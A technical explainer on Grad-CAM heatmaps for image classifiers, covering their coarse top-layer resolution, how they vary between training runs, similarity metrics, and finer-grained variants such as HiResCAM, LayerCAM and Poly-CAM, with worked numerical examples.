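# Grad-CAM at top and intermediate layers: coarse resolution and variation between training runs

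## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap and what can change it

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Given a photograph and a class, such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap that is bright over the parts that raised the network's score for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* and applied it to a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had picked up a gender stereotype from its training photographs. After they balanced the photographs and retrained the network, the heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

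How much we can conclude from a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on its resolution and on whether training the same network again on the same photographs would produce the same heatmap. Both properties follow from how Grad-CAM calculates the heatmap.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Many standard classifiers take grids of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across the grids. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the products to get one number. These numbers form a new grid, the feature map. A layer has many kernels, often hundreds, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. Because the layer applies the same kernel at every position, the kernel's feature map has high values wherever the image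 contains a particular pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or something closer to an ear or a wheel in the late ones. After most convolutions the network applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Stride and pooling shrink the grids along the way. The stride is the distance the window moves between positions, so a stride of 2 skips every other position and halves the grid's height and width. Pooling replaces each small patch of a feature map with a single number, usually the largest value or the average, and normally has a stride of 2 as well. Some networks finish with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over the whole grid.

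The final layer combines the remaining values into one score per class, called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A gradient is the rate at which a logit changes when a number inside the network increases slightly, and backpropagation computes these rates for every number in the network in one backward pass. Continuing the pass to the pixels produces the input gradient, a heatmap as fine as the image and usually full of speckle, but Grad-CAM stops the pass at a convolutional layer.

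### The original class activation map

Grad-CAM grew out of a simpler method. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single layer of weights. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving aside a constant term, the logit is

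$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The second form only changes the order of addition, so that the bracket holds one number for each position in the grid. These numbers are the class activation map. Their average is the logit, so the map shows exactly how much each position in the last grid contributed to the logit.

The method works only if the network has this ending. Popular networks of the time, such as VGG, ended in fully connected layers, which mix all the positions together. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolution and global average pooling, then trained the altered networks further. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and the map explained the altered network rather than the original one that people used.

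### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need for surgery by reading the weights off the gradients. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer and the logit $y^c$ of the chosen class.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every feature map, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
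3. Average the gradients over the grid, separately for each channel. This gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

5. Rescale the result for display, usually to run from 0 to 1, and stretch it to the size of the image by interpolation.

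The ReLU in the fourth step sets negative cells to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. Negative cells tend to belong to other objects in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the brightest region and checking whether it matched the labelled object. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%.

For a network that already ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, the gradient at every cell of channel $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$. Averaging leaves this value unchanged, and the rescaling removes the constant $Z$. Grad-CAM at the last layer therefore gives the class activation map with its negative part removed. This applies to ResNets, the networks with shortcut connections that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). At any earlier layer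 the gradient varies from cell to cell, so the averaging in step 3 becomes an approximation. Even when the averaging is exact, the weight $\alpha^c_k$ describes only the effect of a small change in the channel. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues caution that this local sensitivity need not match what a feature contributes causally.

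### A worked example with two channels

Take a layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid. Suppose that channel 1 is high where there are pointed ears and channel 2 where there are floppy ones, and that the class is "cat". The feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and backpropagation gives the gradients of the cat logit as

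$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The four gradients of channel 1 average to $\alpha_1 = 1$, and those of channel 2 to $\alpha_2 = -0.5$. The weighted sum and its positive part are

$$1 \cdot A^1 - 0.5 \cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

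After division by the largest value, the top row reads 1 and 0.125, and both bottom cells are 0. The finished map doesn't show that the bottom left cell held evidence against "cat" while the bottom right held no evidence. Averaging also hides the fact that the logit was twice as sensitive to channel 1 in the top left cell as in the top right, because both cells received the weight 1. All the information about position in a Grad-CAM map therefore comes from the feature maps.

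### 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels

A Grad-CAM map has as many cells as each feature map it is computed from, and the network's strides determine that number. In the ResNets that He and colleagues describe, the first convolution, the pooling after it, and the last three of the four stages each halve the width and height with a stride of 2. A 224-pixel input therefore gives the following grids.

| Layer | Grid | Numbers in the map | Width of one cell in pixels |
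|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 12,544 | 2 |
| First stage | 56×56 | 3,136 | 4 |
| Second stage | 28×28 | 784 | 8 |
| Third stage | 14×14 | 196 | 16 |
| Fourth stage (top) | 7×7 | 49 | 32 |

A top-layer map thus describes 50,176 pixels with 49 numbers, each covering a square of 1,024 pixels. The architecture sets the width of a cell, so the number of cells depends on the size of the input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) runs a small ResNet on smaller images, and its four stages have grids with 24, 12, 6 and 3 cells per side, which leaves nine numbers for a top-layer map. VGG gives a finer map because its last convolutional layer has a 14×14 grid.

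Grid size appears to affect how well the network locates objects. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7×7, with a version shortened to give a 14×14 grid. The share of images on which all five of the network's best guesses failed to locate the object fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, even though the shortened network was worse at naming objects. They attributed the improvement to the finer grid. The shortened network also had an extra convolutional layer and its own average-pooling ending, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grid size.

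### Why a cell depends on more than its own square

It is tempting to read a bright cell as a statement about the 32-pixel square beneath it. The region of the image that can affect a cell, its receptive field, is much larger. Each convolution draws on neighbouring cells, which drew on their own neighbours in the layer before. Three 3×3 convolutions in a row already reach a 7×7 patch, in the example that *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives. For layers with kernel sizes $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width as

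$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i<l} s_i .$$

The first two operations of a ResNet are a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 pooling, each with a stride of 2. After them, the cells are 4 pixels apart, and the formula gives a window of $1 + 6 + 2 \times 2 = 11$ pixels for each cell. At the top of a 50-layer ResNet, the cells are 32 pixels apart and, according to Araujo and colleagues' table, each window is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. With the offsets they list, each of the 49 cells can in principle depend on every pixel.

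In practice, pixels near the centre of the field influence a cell far more, because many more paths through the network connect them to it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that in simplified networks this influence falls off roughly like a bell curve. For $n$ layers of $k \times k$ kernels with equal weights and a stride of 1, the curve's standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$ pixels. Twenty 3×3 layers can reach across 41 pixels, but the standard deviation is only about 3.7. The influence also spread as networks trained, so a cell's effective reach depends on training as well as architecture. A bright cell is therefore reasonable evidence about its surroundings, but the area it reflects has no sharp border, and something further away may also have contributed.

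Stretching the map to the size of the image does not fix any of this. If bilinear interpolation stretches the top row of the worked example to four pixels, with the old values at the ends, the row becomes 1, 0.71, 0.42, 0.125. The two middle values are calculated only from the outer two, so they add no information about the pixels they cover. The smooth contours that people associate with Grad-CAM come mostly from this interpolation.

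### Three kinds of variation

People call heatmaps noisy for at least three reasons. One is apparent noise, which is speckle within a single heatmap from a single network. Anyone can judge it by eye, and a 7×7 map stretched over a photograph will have almost none, whatever the network has learned. A clean map may still be unfaithful to the network, as Eshghi and colleagues note of visually sharp maps.

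Sensitivity to the input is how much the heatmap changes when the network stays fixed and the image differs slightly, through a shift of a few pixels, a change in brightness or an adversarial perturbation, which is meant to cause a wrong answer. Selvaraju and colleagues report that their maps are robust to adversarial perturbations, but that result concerns one network with one set of weights.

Training noise is the variation in an image's heatmap when the network is retrained. Training starts from random weights and then goes through the photographs in random order, a small batch at a time. He et al. used batches of 256 and also cropped and mirrored the photographs at random. Two runs with the same data and settings will make different random choices and end with different weights, often at nearly the same accuracy. Channel 12 of one network need not correspond to channel 12 of the other,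 so the comparison has to use the finished heatmaps. Their repeatability is how closely they agree.

Grad-CAM is deterministic, so repeating it with the same network, image, class and layer gives the same map, apart from rounding in the last digits on some hardware. The network has to be in prediction mode, because some components, such as dropout, behave randomly during training. If two training runs give different maps for the same photograph, the difference comes from the networks. Detecting training noise therefore requires training another network rather than running Grad-CAM again on the same one.

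In the example of the doctors and nurses, Selvaraju and colleagues compared one network trained on the skewed photographs with one trained on the balanced set, and attributed the change in the heatmaps to the data. They are probably right, since the network trained on the balanced set also did well on a balanced test set. But retraining alone could have caused some of the change, and training another network on the skewed photographs would have shown how much.

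### Measuring agreement between heatmaps

The usual metrics for heatmaps do not measure repeatability. The table of metrics in the review by Eshghi and colleagues includes tests that delete the brightest pixels and measure how the prediction changes, and tests that compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The closest to a repeatability test is a sanity check that randomises the weights or labels to see whether the map changes, as it should. None of these tests compares two networks trained separately on the same task. Studies that do so mostly use general measures of image similarity.

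Correlation asks whether two maps rise and fall together across positions. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores overall brightness. A variant, rank correlation, uses only the order of the values. Overlap takes the highest-scoring pixels of each map, perhaps the top 10%, and reports what share they have in common, which suits a reader who only cares where the hot spot is. The structural similarity index, SSIM, moves a small window over both maps and compares the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ inside it:

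$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)} .$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1.

All of these measures can make smooth maps look more similar than they are. In the worked example, the first network's map for the cat photograph had 4 and 0.5 in the top row and zeros below. Suppose a second network's map has 1 and 3 in the top row and zeros below. The brightest cells differ, so the top-cell overlap is zero. The correlation is still 0.12, and its only positive contributions come from the two empty cells at the bottom.

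SSIM gives more credit for regions that are empty in both maps. In a window where both maps are zero, the formula reduces to $C_1C_2/C_1C_2 = 1$, a perfect score. Two maps that are zero except for one bright patch each, covering a tenth of the image in entirely different places, have an average SSIM between 0.7 and 0.8, because roughly three quarters of the windows are empty in both. Grad-CAM maps routinely have empty regions because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

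Smoothness also makes chance agreement more likely. Correlations between pairs of random maps scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 if each map has 50,176 independent numbers and about 0.14 if it has 49. A correlation of 0.2 between two unrelated 7×7 maps is therefore not unusual, and stretching the maps to full size does not make it more significant. Chance overlap is also common. If each map marks five of its 49 cells at random, there is a 43% chance that they share at least one. Smoothness also affects how much a small shift matters. After a shift of five pixels, a broad blob still correlates almost perfectly with the original, while a speckled map may not correlate with it at all. Comparing the SSIM of a top-layer map with the SSIM of an input gradient therefore partly measures how blurred the two are.

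Real photographs add a further bias because the subject is usually near the middle, so the maps from any two competent networks will tend to be brighter there. Comparing maps on their original grid avoids counting interpolated pixels as evidence, but empty regions and central subjects can still raise the score. Without a baseline, an SSIM of 0.8 could mean that both networks detected the same object, or that their maps mostly matched where the picture was empty. It helps more to compare the first network's map for one photograph with the second network's map for another, then see how much higher the score is when the photographs match. With many trained networks, one can also divide the average map by the spread around it to get a signal-to-noise ratio.

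## Why gradients taken at higher layers look cleaner

Input gradients are usually speckled, while Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer are smooth but show little detail. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) looked for a compromise by computing heatmaps at the layers in between. These hidden layers often gave better heatmaps than the input or the last convolutional layer, but the advantage over Grad-CAM depended on the method, and some hidden layers also gave noisy heatmaps.

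### Heatmaps from the middle of the network

Herdt and colleagues scored heatmaps from four classifiers. Three classified ImageNet photographs: a ResNet34, a ResNet50, and a second ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. The fourth, a ResNet18, detected tumours in Camelyon16, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes.

They computed three kinds of heatmap at the input and at layers throughout each network. The simplest was the gradient of the logit. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLift also compares the image with a blank one and divides the change in the logit among the activations that changed. For comparison, they ran Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

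Two tests, deletion and insertion, measured whether the heatmaps highlighted pixels that mattered to the network's prediction. Deletion greys out the pixels in order, brightest in the heatmap first, and tracks the probability of the class. If the heatmap is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a low score is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a high score is better. The table gives each method's best score on the two standard ImageNet networks and the network stage that produced it.

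| Network and test | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, insertion | 0.679 (second) | 0.663 (second) | 0.559 (fourth) | 0.648 |
| ResNet34, deletion | 0.045 (first) | 0.052 (first) | 0.081 (first) | 0.127 |
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.706 (third) | 0.683 (fourth) | 0.531 (third) | 0.684 |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.044 (first) | 0.052 (first) | 0.071 (first) | 0.147 |

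On these two networks, all three methods did better at a hidden layer than at the input. Across the four networks and two tests, a hidden layer had the top score in six of the eight cases. One exception was the insertion test on the adversarially trained ResNet50, where integrated gradients at the input scored highest, at 0.544 against 0.397 for Grad-CAM. Adversarially trained networks tend to have much cleaner input gradients, as Kim, Seo and colleagues note in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), so there was probably less to gain from using a higher layer.

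The comparison with Grad-CAM is less clear-cut. DeepLift beat it on both tests, and integrated gradients did too, apart from a virtual tie on ResNet50 insertion. Plain gradients beat it on deletion but lost by a wide margin on insertion. The selection also gave the hidden layers an advantage, because each of their scores is the best of many combinations of layer and noise-reduction technique, chosen on the same 500 images, whereas Grad-CAM was tried only once per network. The best deletion scores always came from the first stage, while the best insertion scores came from further up.

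The gain in detail was clearest in a fifth network, which outlines tumours in tissue images 1,536 pixels wide. Its input heatmap showed edges and noise, and its last-layer heatmap covered the whole tumour. After noise reduction, the first-stage heatmap highlighted individual cell nuclei.

### Fewer layers to pass back through

The gradient passes through every ReLU between the logit and the layer where it is taken. A ReLU lets the gradient through if its own input was positive and blocks it otherwise. When the image changes slightly, some ReLUs switch on or off and the gradient jumps.

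In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied these jumps in toy networks that map one number to another. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

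The gradient at a unit is a sum over all the paths from that unit to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in a layer are on for any one input, and that a quarter are on for both of any two inputs. Of the paths open for the first input, then, only half stay open for the second at each layer. For a unit $L$ layers below the output of an untrained network, the correlation between the two gradients is

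$$\left(\frac{1/4}{1/2}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

The correlation is 0.25 two layers below the output and about 0.001 ten layers below. Gradients at higher layers should therefore be much more regular.

The effect is weaker in ResNets because their shortcuts carry the gradient past the ReLUs. With batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer to a standard range, the correlation falls only as about $1/\sqrt{L}$, or 0.1 after 100 layers. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to lessen with training. The correlation is also between gradients for different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels in one heatmap. Shattered gradients are a plausible cause of speckle, but the theorem does not prove that they cause it.

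Kim and colleagues studied speckle more directly by following gradients down through Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier. Gradients for irrelevant parts of the image were small in the high layers but grew on the way down, until even plain backgrounds had bright speckle at the input. Their proposed explanation is that a ReLU lets through any positive activation, whether or not it relates to the class, and that repeated multiplication amplifies the resulting gradients.

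To stop noise from building up, they let the gradient through a ReLU only if the product of activation and gradient was in the top 2% for that layer. This removed most of the background noise. Removing the weakest 95% of values from a finished input gradient did not work nearly as well, which suggests that noise accumulates as the gradient passes down through the layers, though the evidence for this is mostly visual.

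Speckle could also be accurate if the network relies on scattered pixels. Kim and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a network on small photographs with a patch of random pixels in the corner. The patch was unrelated to the class, but the input gradients there were not zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gradient measures what would happen if the patch changed. In one version of the experiment, every training image had the same patch, so nothing in training pushed the network to ignore changes to it.

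In a more convincing test, they removed the pixels with the largest input gradients, trained new networks on what was left, and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing random pixels reduced accuracy just as much, with a score of 0.5562 against 0.5568 for the input gradient, where lower means a larger loss. On those photographs, at least, the input gradient was no better than chance at ranking individual pixels.

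### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

Some of the noise has a regular pattern that comes from the way the network shrinks its grids. Herdt and colleagues give the example of a 2×2 kernel that moves across a 16×16 grid with a stride of 2. The windows do not overlap, so each pixel meets only one of the four weights. If the kernel is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the score is the sum of all the outputs, the gradient at each pixel is the weight it met. The gradient therefore repeats this 2×2 block across the whole grid, whatever the image shows. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights and have a gradient of 2.

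Max pooling has a similar effect. It passes the gradient only to the largest value in each patch, so three of the four cells in a 2×2 patch get nothing. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among them. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found checkerboard patterns in a ResNet50's gradients after max pooling. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar increase in fine-grained variation, so the architecture was responsible rather than training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced this variation.

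A gradient taken at the top of a ResNet avoids the five grid-halving steps that a gradient must pass back through to reach the pixels. But the noise does not increase steadily toward the pixels. In Herdt and colleagues' ResNet34 examples, the input heatmaps looked smooth, while those from hidden layers had strong checkerboard patterns. The wide, overlapping windows of the first convolution may blur the pattern before it reaches the pixels.

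They tried several remedies. The simplest changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution, it averages the gradient with three copies of itself, one shifted a cell across, one down and one diagonally. In the example above, every pixel then has a gradient of $(1+1+1-1)/4 = 0.5$, and the pattern is gone. Another remedy replaces the strided convolutions with layers that shrink the grid smoothly, and trains these layers to reproduce the original outputs. The ResNet50's accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05%.

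Herdt and colleagues measured apparent noise using total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring cells. For plain gradients, it fell by an average of 19.5% with the shifted copies and 12.6% with the replacement layers. Using shifted copies in the forward pass as well produced the smoothest heatmaps, reducing total variation by 21.8%, but also the least faithful ones, with DeepLift's deletion scores 44.2% worse on average. It also lowered the ResNet34's accuracy from 73.29% to 53.25%.

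Muzellec and colleagues filtered the fine patterns out of input gradients without moving to a higher layer. On a ResNet50, this raised the insertion score minus the deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28, about three quarters of the way to Grad-CAM's 0.31. They had chosen the amount of filtering to maximise this score on a separate set of images. In another test, the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the unfiltered gradient did, so the fine patterns probably held little information.

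### What averaging over the grid cancels

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the grid before using them. Suppose that the gradient in each cell of a 7×7 grid is off by a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the 49 errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{49} = \sigma/7$. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, it is

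$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{49} + \frac{48}{49}\,\rho}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the reduction from a factor of 7 to 2.9, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.4. The gradients of different cells are likely to be somewhat correlated because they pass back through many of the same units.

At the top of a ResNet, all the cells in a channel have the same gradient, so averaging over them changes nothing. Averaging matters in networks such as VGG, whose fully connected layers weight each cell differently, and at the earlier layers of any network. On the 56×56 grid of a ResNet's first stage, averaging would shrink independent errors by a factor of 56.

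Averaging also changes how the remaining errors look. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so an error in that weight makes the whole feature map count for too much or too little, but doesn't add speckle. A Grad-CAM map can therefore look clean even when its weights are badly wrong.

The ReLU also removes any variation among negative cells, and interpolation spaces neighbouring values from a 7×7 grid about 32 pixels apart, too far for pixel-sized speckle to appear.

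### A bright cell with no effect on the score

The average discards information about where in the grid each channel mattered. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a method that keeps it. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k,$$

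where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Take a network with one channel on a 2×2 grid, followed by a single fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell. The gradients are then equal to the weights. Suppose the activations and gradients are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

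Leaving aside any constant term, the logit is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. The gradients average to 1, so the Grad-CAM map is identical to $A$, and its brightest cell is at the bottom right. But that cell has a weight of zero. Its activation could be 0 or 100 and the logit would still be 7. The HiResCAM map is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which adds up to the logit and gives the bottom right cell no credit.

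For any network that ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly how much each cell contributed. This is not guaranteed for networks with several fully connected layers, or for earlier layers. In ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, which end in global average pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer. Averaging the gradients therefore did not distort the ResNet maps that Herdt and colleagues used for comparison, although those maps were coarse.

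The same error occurs in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet with some of its weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels could not affect the output. Its top-five accuracy was still 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for an unrestricted version. They then gave it images with two animals of the same kind, one mostly or entirely in those bottom rows.

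They measured how much of a heatmap fell in the strip by dividing the norm of that part (the square root of its summed squares) by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on one set of 100 images and 0.216 on another. A uniformly bright map would score 0.49, so Grad-CAM highlighted the strip less than the rest of the image, but it still highlighted an area that had no influence. HiResCAM scored zero, but its maps were blank over 61% of the image when only 24% was invisible. They left out pixels just above the strip that could affect the score through cells higher in the grid.

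Draelos and Carin also tested how heatmaps from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM look to people. They modified a ResNet34 to end in a fully connected layer without pooling, so that the two methods would give different maps. They then showed workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, with both maps in a pair made from the same network, image and class. In all 20 object classes, the workers picked Grad-CAM as the smoother or rounder map more often than HiResCAM. For television screens, the split was 80% to 20%. The maps in each pair differed only in how the gradients were treated, so averaging the gradients makes heatmaps look smoother.

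The Grad-CAM maps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM, even though HiResCAM exactly accounted for this network's scores. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object is the wrong test of an explanation, since a network may recognise a train by its tracks. In chest scans, they found that Grad-CAM could make it look as though a network had based a lung finding on the heart or the body wall, when HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

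### One network at a time

None of these comparisons measures whether a heatmap would stay similar if the network were retrained. Muzellec and colleagues tested stability by adding random noise to the images and measuring how much the heatmaps changed. Grad-CAM heatmaps changed less than input-gradient heatmaps (0.31 against 0.67), but the network was the same throughout.

Averaging gradients over the grid is no reason to expect higher-layer heatmaps to vary less between training runs. If retraining a ResNet changes the weight that connects a channel to a class, the channel's gradient for that class changes by the same amount in all 49 top-layer cells. The average changes by that amount too, and the new heatmap can look as clean as the old one.

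## Attempts to recover fine detail from earlier layers

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids and so give sharper heatmaps, but these heatmaps often highlight edges all over the photograph, whichever class they are meant to explain. Several methods try to combine the fine grids of early layers with the class information in late ones.

A coarse grid limits how well a heatmap can outline an object. In *F-CAM*, Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) shrank hand-drawn outlines of objects to the size of a heatmap and stretched them back to full size. The results no longer matched the original outlines, even though the test involved no classifier.

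### One weight for every edge in the picture

Channels in early layers respond to edges and textures that occur in almost every kind of object. Suppose a channel responds to vertical edges and the photograph shows a dog in front of a fence. If the channel's single Grad-CAM weight is positive, its contribution to the heatmap highlights the fence as well as the dog, and highlights the fence more strongly if the fence has sharper edges. A single weight is less of a problem near the top of the network, where a channel may respond only to the dog's face.

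Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, measured how heatmaps deteriorate from layer to layer. They computed maps at five layers of a VGG16 and a ResNet50 for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and scored each map by insertion score minus deletion score, so higher is better. They set the channel weights by masking the image rather than from gradients, but each channel still had only one weight, as in Grad-CAM.

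On VGG16, the score fell steadily from 0.42 at the last block to 0.26 at the first. On ResNet50, it rose from 0.33 at the top to 0.39 one stage earlier, where the grid is 14×14, and was still 0.37 at the stage before that. It then dropped to 0.27, and to 0.22 at the first convolution. Using a layer one or two stages earlier can therefore help, at least in some networks, but the finest grids gave the worst maps.

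### LayerCAM: a separate weight at each location

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM* (2021), dropped the averaging step and gave each cell of each channel its own weight. The weight is the gradient at that cell if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\, A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The vertical-edge channel can now contribute to the map at the dog but not at the fence, provided the gradients at the fence are negative or close to zero. Jiang and colleagues compute maps at several layers and merge them into one. The detail comes entirely from the network's activations and gradients, so the method requires no assumptions about what objects look like.

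LayerCAM's formula is the same as HiResCAM's except that it discards negative gradients. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 in a cell, with gradients of 3 and −3. HiResCAM gives the cell $6 - 6 = 0$, whereas LayerCAM gives it 6. LayerCAM can therefore show strong evidence for a class in a cell where the evidence for and against it cancels out.

Belharbi and colleagues tested LayerCAM on photographs of birds. They drew a box around the highlighted area and measured the share of photographs on which it overlapped the labelled box by more than 50%. Averaged over three types of network, LayerCAM succeeded on 78.6% and Grad-CAM on 68.2%. A blob placed at the centre of every photograph, which requires no network, would have scored 59.7%. On OpenImages, a more varied collection, they compared the maps with outlines pixel by pixel, and LayerCAM scored 61.3 and Grad-CAM 61.2.

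Finer grids may not explain the gain on birds. Grad-CAM++, a 2018 variant that gives each channel a single weight based only on positive gradients, scored 76.4%. Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore did not require separate weights for each location.

Faithfulness improved less consistently. In Englebert and colleagues' tests, LayerCAM raised the insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.40 to 0.44 on VGG16, but it tied with Grad-CAM at 0.35 on ResNet50. They also found LayerCAM's maps visibly noisier than those of other class activation methods, and attributed the noise to the gradients.

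### Poly-CAM: early detail inside late regions

Poly-CAM, the method that Englebert and colleagues proposed, starts with an ordinary map at the last layer and sharpens it one layer at a time. At each step, it stretches the current map to the next finer grid and multiplies it by a map from that layer:

$$P^c_l = N\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_{l,k} A^k_l\Big)\Big) \odot U\big(P^c_{l+1}\big).$$

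Here $U$ is the stretching operation, and $w^c_{l,k}$ is the weight of channel $k$ in layer $l$. $N$ divides each fine cell by the average of its block, the group of fine cells that one coarse cell covers.

Suppose that the late map has a value of 0.8 throughout an area, and that one block of the early map there contains

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block's average is 2, so dividing by it gives 2, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, which still average 0.8. The late layer therefore sets the block's overall importance, while the early layer determines how it is distributed within the block. When Englebert and colleagues left out the division, the maps highlighted only a few high-contrast features, such as eyes and beaks.

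To find a channel's weight, Poly-CAM stretches the channel's feature map over the photograph as a mask. It measures the probability of the class with only the active areas visible, and again with those areas hidden. The best version uses both measurements. Masking avoids noisy gradients but requires extra passes through the network for every channel. In Belharbi and colleagues' timings on a ResNet50, Score-CAM, which weights channels by masking at the last layer only, took 9.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.028 seconds for Grad-CAM.

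Poly-CAM's insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.46 on VGG16 and 0.39 on ResNet50, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 for Grad-CAM. The improvement may not have come from the fine detail. On VGG16, the first sharpening step raised the score from 0.42 to 0.45, and the remaining three steps added only 0.01. On ResNet50, the final map scored no higher than the single map one stage below the top. RISE, which produces smooth maps by averaging the effects of 6,000 random masks, also scored 0.39 on ResNet50.

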